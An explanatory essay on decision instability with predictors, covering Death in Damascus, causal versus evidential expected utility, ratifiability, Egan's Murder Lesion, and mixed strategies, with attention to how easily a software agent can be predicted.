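# What an AI Agent Should Do When No Option Is Stable Against a Predictor

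## A predictor who makes every choice look wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. The usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In most problems, the uncertain part is unrelated to the agent's own thinking. For example, packing an umbrella has no effect on whether it rains.

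In some decision problems, a predictor (a person, a machine or an imaginary being) has forecast the agent's choice and fixed part of the situation accordingly. The agent then chooses without seeing the forecast. In some of these problems, every option looks like a mistake once the agent settles on it, because settling on it is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, and in that case another option would have been better. If the agent changes its mind, the same reasoning applies to the new choice. Philosophers call this decision instability and have used it since the late 1970s to test theories of rational choice. It also matters in practice, because the agent may be a computer program, and people can often predict a program much better than they can predict one another.

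### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the tale back through a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham to versions from the ninth century and probably earlier.

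Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book that lists a time and a city for each person, and a person dies if and only if he is in the listed city at that time. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows that the book has an entry for him for tomorrow, but not which city it lists. He would take being in Damascus tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and being in Aleppo as strong evidence that it lists Aleppo.

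Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0. The rows below are the man's acts and the columns are the possible predictions.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 10 | 0 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so the man cannot choose without some view about where Death will be.

### Two kinds of expected utility

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities he should use. The disagreement depends on the difference between a sign and a cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss comes up heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. Similarly, the man's staying in Damascus is a sign that Death will be there, but it doesn't affect where Death goes, because the entry is already in the book.

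Causal expected utility ignores such signs. It weights each state of the world that the agent cannot influence by the probability the agent gives that state now, whatever the act. Evidential expected utility takes the signs into account, and weights each state by its probability given that the agent does the act in question. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives formulas that come to this:

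causal expected utility of A = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the value of doing A when the state is S, P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, and the sum runs over the states. Gibbard and Harper wrote U for the first of the two quantities, which measures how well an act serves the agent's goals, and V for the second, which measures how welcome the news of that act would be.

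Suppose Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Given that he stays, he has a 1% chance of living, so the evidential expected utility of staying is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Fleeing also has an evidential expected utility of 0.1. The evidentialist is therefore indifferent and can choose either city without regret.

For the causal calculation, let p be the man's current probability that Death will be in Damascus. Fleeing is then worth 10p and staying 10(1 − p), so fleeing is better when p is above one half and staying is better when it is below. But p depends on what the man expects himself to do. Suppose p starts at 0.7. Fleeing is worth 7 and staying 3, so he decides to flee. He now expects to go to Aleppo, and he knows how well Death predicts, so p drops to perhaps 0.1. Staying is now worth 9 and fleeing 1, so he changes his mind and expects to stay, which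 raises p again.

Gibbard and Harper wrote of the man, "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Armendt, who defends causal theory, sees no error in any single step. A rational choice should rest on everything the agent believes at the time, and each verdict was right for the beliefs the man held when he reached it, although reaching it then changed those beliefs.

### Why Newcomb's problem is different

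Not every problem with a predictor produces this wavering. In the most famous one, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, causal decision theory gives a steady answer. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars. The predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she forecast that the agent would take both.

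If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an evidential expected utility of 990,000 and taking both has one of 11,000, so the evidentialist takes one. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the evidentialist will take one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

The causalist treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. If p is now the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 more for every value of p. As the agent grows surer that it will take both boxes, it also grows surer that the opaque box is empty, so both values fall, but the difference between them stays the same. Armendt describes the agent as ending its deliberation highly confident that it will take both boxes and find the opaque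 one empty. This is disappointing to learn, but it gives the agent no reason to choose otherwise.

Causalists and evidentialists give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and each side can stick to its answer. In Death in Damascus, the causalist can't stick to any answer, because which act is better changes with p.

### The travel-cost problem

The original story is symmetrical, so the trouble might look like a mere tie between equally good options, where an agent may pick either. Adding a penalty for travel removes the symmetry. Armendt credits this version to Reed Richter (1984), and Khan gives it numbers: surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1 whatever happens there.

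| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

The evidentialist now has a definite answer, which is to stay. With Death right 99% of the time, staying is worth 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. The difference is exactly the fare. It is the same at any level of accuracy, as long as Death is equally accurate about both cities, because the man is then equally likely to survive whether he stays or flees.

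For the causalist, staying is still worth 10(1 − p), while fleeing is worth 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1. The two are equal at p = 0.55. The fare shifts the balance point slightly, but the man still wavers. When he is sure he will stay, he puts p at 0.99, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. Once he is sure he will flee, p is 0.01, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9.

The two theories agree on the value of the act the man is confident he will do, but disagree on the value of the act he is giving up. If he is sure of staying, both put the value of staying at 0.1, but the causalist values fleeing at 8.9 and the evidentialist values it at −0.9. They differ because the causalist holds the entry in the book fixed when imagining the man fleeing, while the evidentialist lets the entry change with his choice.

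Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, think the causalist's way of imagining the alternative is wrong. Their version has a perfect predictor, a life worth a million dollars and a journey that costs a thousand, because most people would rather spend their last night with their families than travelling. They call the correct decision "rather obvious": the man will die whatever he does, so he should stay and keep the thousand dollars. On their view, the instability appears only when someone imagines the decision changing while the prediction stays the same, which is a strange thing to imagine if the predictor is accurate. The causalist can answer that the prediction was written in the book weeks ago, so one of the two cities is safe tonight and nothing the man does will change which one.

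Both sides can agree that the instability does not depend on a perfect predictor. To a man who is sure he will stay, fleeing looks better once p passes 0.55, so a forecaster who is right 60% of the time is accurate enough to create the problem. At 60%, a man who is sure he will stay values staying at 4 and fleeing at 5, while a man who is sure he will flee values fleeing at 3 and staying at 6. This requires less accuracy than the figure of Death suggests, but whether anyone could forecast choices well enough, and under what conditions, is a further question.

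### Acts, policies and three kinds of predictor

So far the man has had two options, staying and fleeing, and each is a pure act. He could instead toss a coin and let it decide. That would be a mixed act, in which a chance device picks among the pure acts with stated probabilities. A policy, by contrast, is the rule by which an agent picks its acts. It may be mixed, such as "stay with probability 0.7, otherwise flee", or it may give one act a probability of 1, as when an agent always stays. A predictor may know the policy long before the agent acts on it.

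When a choice involves chance, "a reliable predictor" could mean one that foresees how the coin lands or one that foresees only the odds, and the difference matters. For example, a program might stand in for the man and follow the 0.7 policy just described.

An act predictor forecasts the act finally done, even when a chance device selects it. This can be feasible when the device is a computer program, because programs usually calculate their random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and anyone who has the program and the seed can repeat the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Death can predict a pseudorandom source, which the agent cannot, but not a truly random coin. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses Death in Damascus to make a related point about people. Some theorists describe an undecided agent as ending up with one act or the other by chance, which Schwarz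 finds implausible when somebody can predict which act it will be.

A sampling predictor knows the policy's probabilities but not the result of the draw, and she forecasts by making an independent draw from the same probabilities. For example, she might have the program but not its seed, and run it once with a fresh seed. If the program stays 70% of the time, she will forecast "stay" 70% of the time, and her forecast will match the program's act with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the program chose by tossing a fair coin, she would be right only half the time. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) describes a Death who predicts this way. He cannot foresee how the man's coin will land, and tosses one of his own.

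A threshold predictor also uses the probabilities, but it always forecasts the likelier act and breaks ties by a fixed rule. An outsider without access to the program's internals could come close to this by using records of its past behavior. If the program stayed in about 700 of 1,000 logged runs, the outsider would forecast "stay" every time and be right in about 70% of cases.

Once an agent knows its own policy, its act is evidence about the forecast only if it faces an act predictor. Neal shows this for a threshold predictor in Newcomb's problem. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, so a predictor who can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time overall. But a participant who has decided on the 0.8 policy can work out that the forecast was "one box". The forecast is then certain to be right if her randomizing device selects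 one box and certain to be wrong if it selects both. Similarly, in the travel-cost problem, a program that knows it stays with probability 0.7 and faces a threshold predictor can infer that Death is in Damascus before it draws a number. The evidential values of 0.1 and −0.9 therefore apply only to the act predictor, and an agent facing one of the others has to recalculate.

### Why a program is easier to predict than a person

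Neal thinks that a predictor with good statistics could do noticeably better than chance by sorting people into categories, since philosophy students, for instance, very probably choose differently from other people. But near-perfect accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts and surroundings in enough detail to capture whether a certain memory comes to mind at the right moment, or whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical system, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy of a brain would be accurate enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls predicting a person's choice in Newcomb's problem "you-complete", meaning that a machine that could do it reliably would have to contain a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of that person.

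Software is easy to copy because, as Neal notes, designers build digital computers so that their states can be duplicated exactly. A predictor can copy the program, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and see its choice before the original makes it. The forecast is then perfect, and the predictor can rerun the copy with other seeds or in other situations to learn the program's probabilities as well. This requires an entirely artificial environment, without (to use Neal's example) live video from the outside world. If the program browses the web or talks to people, the predictor would also have to foresee the inputs it receives.

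A second way to predict an agent is to inspect its code. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that AI agents might differ strategically from people by conditioning their play on one another's source code, or on predictions of one another's play. They cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz, which showed that programs able to read each other can sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player otherwise does better by defecting. But they also say that the workings of the large neural networks behind today's agents remain largely mysterious, so a person who reads the code and the numbers in the network may learn little about what the agent will do. A predictor that copies and reruns the agent avoids this problem, because it can run the program without understanding it.

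*Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, traces the difficulty to some other part of the environment that behaves like the agent, either because it is a similar agent or because it is a sufficiently good model of the agent. It adds that an accurate predictor may have to keep its forecast private. If the man in Damascus could read the book, for instance, he would go to the other city, and the entry would be false.

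Prediction by copying also changes the causal calculation. An agent who knows that the predictor runs a faithful copy of it may not be able to tell whether it is the original or the copy, and the copy's choice influences the forecast. Neal works this out for Newcomb's problem with human participants. Someone who gives even odds to being the copy, and who cares what the original receives, gains 499,500 dollars on average by taking one box (half of a million less half of a thousand), so the causalist takes one box too. Neal leaves open whether the same answer holds for an AI. The causal values in the travel-cost problem assume the agent knows that the book is already written and that nothing it does now can count as writing it.

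### What the agent can do

Someone facing the travel-cost problem, or designing a program that will face it, has several ways to respond. The first is to test whether each option is ratifiable, meaning that it would still have the highest causal expected utility if the agent were sure of choosing it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, so the agent can instead let a coin or other chance device choose, and hope that Death foresees only the odds. An agent that has no such device, or that faces an act predictor, can deliberate until its beliefs about its own choice stop changing, and then act on them. It can also accept that both cities are unstable and ask which is less bad. Finally, if it can choose a policy before Death makes up the book, that choice can still affect what Death writes.

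## Testing each option for stability

To test whether an option is ratifiable, the agent supposes that it has irrevocably decided on that option and revises its probabilities for the states of the world accordingly. It then uses the revised probabilities to recalculate the causal expected utility of every option. The option is ratifiable if its expected utility is the highest or tied for the highest. The agent repeats this test for each of the other options.

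The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal theory, gives the test as a formula. Let dA stand for the decision to do A. On the supposition that the agent has decided on A, the value of any option B is

U(B | dA) = Σ P(S | dA) × u(B, S)

and A is ratifiable if and only if

U(A | dA) ≥ U(B | dA) for every alternative B.

To test option A, the agent evaluates every option using the probabilities it would have after deciding on A. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives the same condition, but with the probabilities the agent would have after doing A.

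In the travel-cost problem, with Death right 99% of the time, the test uses the same values that made the man waver:

| | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to stay | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Having decided to flee | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Staying would have to win the first row and fleeing the second, and neither does.

Whether an act passes depends on p, the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus, after he decides on that act. Staying passes if p is at most 0.55 after he decides to stay. This would be true if Death were right only 52% of the time, because staying would then be worth 4.8 and fleeing 4.2. Fleeing passes if p is at least 0.55 after he decides to flee. Suppose Death writes "Damascus" for almost everybody, so that p is 0.95 after a decision to stay and 0.9 after a decision to flee. After he decides to flee, fleeing is worth 8 and staying 1, so fleeing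 passes. Both acts fail only if p is above 0.55 after he decides to stay and below 0.55 after he decides to flee.

### Jeffrey's repair of evidential theory

The test began as an attempt to save evidential theory. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey ranked acts by their evidential expected utility, and he wanted a theory of choice that made no use of causal notions. Jeffrey became convinced by Newcomb's problem that this ranking sometimes picks the wrong act. In the second edition (1983), he proposed that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions, a rule he also worded as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel's 1986 *Metatickles and Ratificationism*). In his version, a decision is ratifiable if the act it selects has the highest evidential expected utility by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it.

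Jeffrey's version needs a gap between deciding and acting. To find the evidential value of an alternative, the agent has to imagine deciding on one act and then doing another, perhaps because a stroke or a secretly administered drug intervenes. Jeffrey used the prisoner's dilemma to show why the gap matters. If both prisoners confess, each serves four years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose they think so much alike that each takes his own choice as a near-certain sign of the other's. Each then expects to serve about one year if he stays silent and about four if he confesses, so maximizing evidential expected utility means staying silent. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice, because whatever the other prisoner does, each serves less time if he confesses.

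Suppose one prisoner has made a final decision to confess and is nearly sure that the other will confess too. If an accident then kept him silent, he would learn nothing more about the other prisoner, so he would expect to serve ten years instead of four. Confessing therefore passes the test. If he had decided to stay silent, he would be nearly sure that the other would too, and confessing would shorten his sentence by a year, so silence fails. The same reasoning makes taking both boxes the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey had apparently reached the same answers as causal decision theorists without mentioning causes.

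The argument assumes that one prisoner's failure to carry out his decision is no evidence about what the other will do. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which it is evidence, because whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to stop the other too. A prisoner who decided to confess but stayed silent would then expect the other to stay silent as well. He would expect about one year in prison if he stayed silent and four if he confessed, so confessing would fail the test and silence would pass. Jeffrey still thought confessing was right, and he gave up the doctrine while finishing the second edition.

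Sobel finds van Fraassen's case far-fetched because strokes and drugs would have to affect both prisoners together. He offers a more ordinary one. A man in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is some to buy. He is suggestible, so he expects to go to the lobby only if the signal has influenced him. Going is therefore evidence that there is popcorn, but it does not cause there to be any.

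If he decides to go, he becomes nearly sure that there is popcorn. An accident on the way wouldn't change his mind about that, so going passes. If he decides to stay in his seat, going anyway would still be good news, because the likely explanation would be the signal, so staying fails. Under Jeffrey's rule, he should go to the lobby even though he is nearly sure that he will find nothing there. This case is more damaging than van Fraassen's because it needs no strange coincidence.

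Skyrms adds that Jeffrey could not define ratifiability precisely without the causal judgments he hoped to avoid. The agent has to separate its acts from the states outside its influence, and once it has, it can calculate causal expected utility directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that ratification does not always make the two theories agree. In his later chapter *Decision*, he questioned whether Newcomb problems are properly posed decision problems.

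### The causal version

Causal theorists had their own reason to adopt the test. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, observes that the rule to maximize expected utility is incomplete when taking an option would change the agent's beliefs and thereby the option's value. William Harper proposed to address this by adding to causal theory both Jeffrey's idea and mixed acts from game theory.

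The causal version works even if the agent always does what it decides to do. The agent updates its probabilities once, on the supposition that it has chosen A, and uses them for every option, so it never has to ask what it would learn from doing B after deciding on A. Harper and Weirich therefore evaluate each option on the supposition that the agent does it. The distinction between deciding and acting still matters when a decision has effects of its own or may not be carried out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, driving through a flooded stretch of road would save time, but deciding to do so may be a poor decision because the water could be deep enough to swamp the car.

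In the popcorn case, the causal version gives a better result than Jeffrey's. A man who has decided to stay in his seat is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, so he expects going to be a wasted trip, and staying passes. Going also passes, because deciding to go makes him nearly sure of finding some. Since both options pass, he needs a second rule to choose between them. Schwarz mentions the possibility of taking the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility, which, given the man's present beliefs, is staying in his seat.

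This second rule can also lead to the smaller of two rewards. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards the agent for doing what the demon foresaw. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and a mismatch earns nothing. Both acts are ratifiable. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the demon foresaw the first act, that act has an expected value of 0.9 and the second 0.2, so the rule selects the first. An agent who had settled on the second would have received 2.

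Skyrms proves, however, that if the act an agent chooses stays ratifiable for some period right up to the moment of action, that act has the highest causal expected utility at that moment. The proof requires the agent's probabilities for the states given each act to change smoothly during deliberation.

Harper and Weirich went further and held that an agent can rationally choose an act only if the act is ratifiable. Sobel, despite his criticism of Jeffrey, came to accept this causal maxim too. The maxim rules out both staying and fleeing in the travel-cost problem, and whether that is acceptable depends on one's view of harder cases.

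### The Murder Lesion

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes a case where many people feel sure that one of two unstable options is right. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she shoots and hits, but very badly if she misses, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. If she doesn't shoot, life goes on tolerably. She has trained and thinks she would probably hit. But a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, so most people who shoot have the lesion and miss.

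Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. Joyce lowers the value of a miss to −30 and assumes that Mary will miss if she has the lesion and hit if she doesn't. If L is the probability that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 10(1 − L) − 30L, or 10 − 40L, so she should shoot if L is below 0.25 and refrain if it is above. Mary initially puts L at 0.2, which makes shooting worth 2, so causal theory initially favors it.

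Egan objects that it is irrational, when there are two options, to choose "the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". Mary knows that if she shoots, she very probably has the lesion and will very probably miss. Egan traces the fault to the feature that made causal theory attractive, which is that it evaluates every act using the agent's present beliefs about what causes what. In some cases this correctly ignores mere signs, but here the sign is also evidence of how well the act will work. Egan had been a causal theorist himself, and says he has no theory to replace it.

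The ratifiability test appears to meet the objection, because shooting fails the test. On Joyce's numbers, people with the lesion shoot 80% of the time and people without it 10% of the time. If Mary starts with a 20% probability of having the lesion, deciding to shoot raises it to two-thirds, which makes shooting worth about −16.7, against 0 for refraining. This assumes that her decision is as good a sign of the lesion as the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that versions of causal theory that include ratification avoid Egan's objection, because they account for the evidence an option provides about its own outcome.

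But refraining fails too. If Mary decides to refrain, the probability that she has the lesion falls to about 0.05, and shooting is then worth about 7.9, while refraining is worth 0. Both acts fail as long as deciding to shoot puts that probability above 0.25 and deciding to refrain puts it below. The test therefore doesn't support Egan's judgment that Mary should refrain. His own principle doesn't clearly support it either, because if Mary refrains, she will be confident that shooting would have turned out better.

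Those who side with Egan have to rely on the intuition that shooting is the wrong choice. Armendt thinks people have this intuition because they start with Mary's initial beliefs, see that these favor shooting, realize that her preference for shooting means she probably has the lesion, and stop there. Once Mary believes she probably has the lesion, causal theory also favors refraining. If she went one step further, her inclination to refrain would reassure her about her aim. On Armendt's view, the verdict to shoot was right for Mary's earlier beliefs, but Egan still attributes it to causal theory after those beliefs have changed.

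Joyce suspects that the intuition reflects how the story presents gains and losses. In his variation, Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Killing him is worth 0, letting him go ahead is worth −10, and shooting and missing is worth −40. Every value is 10 lower than before, so the choice has the same structure, but people feel less comfortable about not shooting. If changing the story can weaken the judgment without changing the decision problem, the judgment is poor evidence against a theory.

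Egan has a second case that is harder to dismiss this way. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he would like a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Egan reports that some people don't share his intuition about Mary, but that nearly everyone agrees Paul should not press the button. Both options again fail the test, because a Paul who refrains will be confident that he is not a psychopath and could have pressed safely. *Smokers and psychos* defends causal theory on different grounds, arguing that if it is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. This argument will not persuade someone who rejects causal theory's answer to Newcomb's problem.

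### When the only stable option is a terrible one

The travel-cost problem and the Murder Lesion have no ratifiable pure act, so a defender of the maxim could treat them as special cases where it needs supplementing. Cases where a ratifiable act looks absurd are more awkward for the maxim. Schwarz constructs one in *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021) by adding a third city and a different god. Dionysos has probably foreseen where the man will go, even if the man is undecided until the last moment. If he foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet the man there and involve him in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he foresaw Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. Another god is waiting in Homs to torture the man savagely, whatever Dionysos foresaw.

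| | Dionysos foresaw Aleppo | Dionysos foresaw Damascus | Dionysos foresaw Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If the forecast is practically certain to be right, the man who decides on Aleppo expects a loss of 1 there and none in Damascus, so Aleppo fails. Damascus fails for the same reason. If he decides on Homs, he expects gas in the other two cities, and torture in Homs (−20) is better than death (−25). Homs therefore passes, and following the maxim leads to torture when he could have had only a mildly unpleasant evening. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Dmitri Gallow pointed out that the case resembles Skyrms's older puzzle about three shells.

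Schwarz sees how a causalist might defend going to Homs. The gas is already in place because Dionysos predicted that the man would be rational, and nothing the man does now will remove it. He might wish that Dionysos had expected him to be irrational and given him better options, just as someone who takes both boxes might wish that the predictor had expected her to take only one.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is weaker than it looks. Taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done, but Homs is the best choice only if the man is already about two-thirds sure that Dionysos foresaw it. If he begins by thinking that Dionysos foresaw one of the other cities, going to Homs leaves him at least 9 worse off than going elsewhere. The reasoning therefore supports going to Homs only for a man who is already convinced he is going there.

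Schwarz leaves the case open but suggests that the man could avoid Homs by testing groups of options as well as single ones. "Aleppo or Damascus" would count as one option whose value is the average of its members' values. If the man knows he will go to one of the two and thinks each forecast equally likely, the pair is worth −0.5 and Homs −10, so the pair is ratifiable although neither city is. He would pick the best ratifiable group, discard everything outside it, and then face a smaller problem with less at stake. If that problem has no stable answer either, he may choose either city under Schwarz's proposal. Adopting the proposal would also mean accepting that an agent may choose an unratifiable act when a ratifiable one is available.

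### What a failed test means

The argument for forbidding unratifiable acts is that an agent who chooses one knows it will regret the choice as soon as it can no longer be undone. The agent would then be acting against a judgment it expects to make with more information, which seems irrational.

In the travel-cost problem, this argument rules out both cities, though the man has to be in one of them tomorrow. A mixed act may still be ratifiable, but if he has no coin, or if Death foresees how coins land, defenders of the maxim need another answer. Schwarz lists several possibilities. The man may be in a genuine dilemma where every act is forbidden, or decision theory may give no verdict on his case. It may be indeterminate which acts are permissible, or a backup rule may choose among the unstable acts. Schwarz favors none of these outright, but he wants decision theory to serve as an instruction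 for building an ideal agent, and an instruction that fails whenever no act is ratifiable would be incomplete. A designer has the same reason to want a backup rule, because the program will do something even when no act is ratifiable.

Joyce sees some merit in the idea that unratifiability is a reason against an act, but denies that it is decisive when every pure act is unratifiable. He holds that in such problems no single act is the right one and none is categorically wrong. Once Mary has considered everything she can learn by deliberating, she may shoot or refrain, even though she will regret either. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, by contrast, holds that foreseeable regret counts against an act's rationality.

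Armendt holds that failing the test does not rule out an act. In these problems the agent can foresee regretting any pure act, so it cannot use regret to tell which act is worse. It should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility given its beliefs when it stops deliberating. A man who stops with p at 0.7 should flee. One who stops with p at 0.4 should stay, because staying is worth 6 at that point and fleeing is worth 3. Skyrms, crediting Wlodek Rabinowicz, similarly advises that an agent who sees that a problem has no ratifiable act may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

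Armendt is right that a pass or fail result can't separate two acts that both fail, but the test also shows how badly each one fails. Staying falls short of fleeing by 8.8 after a decision to stay, and fleeing falls short of staying by 10.8 after a decision to flee. Some philosophers use these shortfalls to rank the unstable options. Armendt's advice instead makes the choice depend on the value of p when the man stops thinking, so two men with the same information about Death could end up in different cities because one was interrupted sooner.

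The absence of a ratifiable act also limits what an agent can know about itself. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows it will choose an act with the highest causal expected utility, and knows how it will break any tie, it can be sure beforehand that it will choose a ratifiable act. He also describes a "mean demon" who makes the agent lose 50 for one act or 100 for the other if the demon foresaw it. Neither act is ratifiable, so no agent facing the demon can know both things about itself. An agent that doesn't know how it will break ties can still know that it will maximize causal expected utility, but only if it gives the two forecasts probabilities of exactly two-thirds and one-third, which make the acts equally good. In the travel-cost problem, the corresponding probability that Death will be in Damascus is 0.55. A program that follows causal decision theory in that problem cannot know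 in advance both that it will follow the theory and how it will break a tie.

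## Letting a chance device choose

Suppose the man has a device that picks a city with whatever probabilities he sets, and Death is a sampling predictor, who draws independently from the same probabilities. If the man stays with probability q, Death goes to Damascus with probability q too, so a man who has settled on q should set p equal to q. In the travel-cost problem, staying is then worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 10q − 1.

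Because the two draws are independent, the mixed act is worth the average of these values, weighted by q and 1 − q. If one pure act is better than the other, the average is lower than the value of the better act, so the man would do better not to mix. A mixed act is therefore ratifiable only if the pure acts are equally good:

10(1 − q) = 10q − 1, which gives q = 0.55

When q is 0.55, staying, fleeing and the mixed act are all worth 4.5. No other mixed act passes. If q is 0.7, for example, staying is worth 3, fleeing 6 and the mixed act 3.9, so the man would rather flee. If q is 0.4, staying is worth 6, fleeing 3 and the mixed act 4.2, so he would rather stay. In the plain Death in Damascus, which has no fare, the same calculation gives q = 0.5 and a value of 5.

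This is a large improvement on the pure acts. Against the same predictor, a man who always stays gets 0 and one who always flees gets −1. (The mixed act that earns most on average is slightly different from the ratifiable one.)

### Harper's argument from game theory

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, defended causal theory by comparing unstable decisions with games. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is often no pair of pure choices that both players would keep after learning the other's. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wishes he had shown the other face. If the players may randomize, there is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. Game theorists still ask for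 an equilibrium when only randomizing can provide one, and Harper sees no more reason to give up the demand for ratifiability when only a mixed act can meet it.

He also argues that game theorists already reason as causalists do. Suppose a player is sure that her opponent will foresee her choice and make the best reply to it. His best reply leaves her with 3 if she chooses her first option and 2 if she chooses her second, so the evidentialist takes the first. But her choice is only evidence of what he will do and has no influence on him. The second option is better for her whichever choice he makes (10 instead of 3 against one, and 2 instead of 0 against the other), and game theorists recommend it.

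Reed Richter had used a different problem to argue for evidential theory. Two partners expect to choose alike. Each gets 10 if both take the first option, loses 1,000 if both take the second, and gets 100 if they choose differently. The evidentialist takes the first option and expects 10, but for the causalist neither pure act is stable. Harper assumes that the partners will also use the same probabilities if they randomize. Taking the first option with probability 0.9244 is then ratifiable and has an expected value of 16.8. An evidentialist with the same device would choose the same probability, because it has the highest expected value. The example therefore doesn't favor either theory once the partners can randomize.

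Mixed acts can also help an agent whose only stable pure act is a bad one, as in Skyrms's three-shell puzzle. If the predictor foresees that the agent will take shell 1, he puts 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If he foresees shell 2, he puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If he foresees shell 3, he puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act. But if the predictor can foresee only the agent's odds and not the outcome, taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, with an expected value of about $73. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's present beliefs, so an agent would choose shell 1 only if practically certain that the predictor foresaw it.

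The comparison with games needs care when the problem isn't symmetrical. Harper considers a version in which staying carries a small bonus, and he still recommends even odds. This is correct if Death is an opponent who will exploit any other policy. In the travel-cost problem, a man who tosses a fair coin can expect 4.5 wherever Death goes. If he stayed with probability 0.55, an opponent who knew this would go to Damascus, and the man could expect only 4.05. In the equilibrium of this game, the man uses even odds and Death goes to Damascus with probability 0.55, which makes the man's two acts equally good. A note in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* gives a similar pair of probabilities for another uneven version, with one half for the chooser and 5/9 for the predictor. A sampling predictor, however, copies the man's odds instead of trying to win, so the man himself has to stay with probability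 0.55 for his two acts to be equally good.

Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixed act the man chooses but not how the device will come out. If a man has no device and his deliberation leaves him evenly divided, he "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", in Harper's words. If something then forces him to act, he is equally likely to go to either city, and Harper again assumes that Death cannot foresee which. Much of the later debate is about whether Harper may assume this.

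### Why follow the coin?

When q is 0.55, staying and every mixed act are each worth 4.5, so the man seems to have no reason to use the device. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls this kind of equilibrium "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying". Once the man has settled on 0.55, no other option is better, but all are just as good. If he concludes that he may as well stay, a predictor who knows him well will have foreseen this and sent Death to Damascus.

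This difficulty also arises in other problems. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that in standard decision theory an agent is never required to randomize, and may do so only among options it ranks equally, because any chance of choosing a worse option lowers its expected utility.

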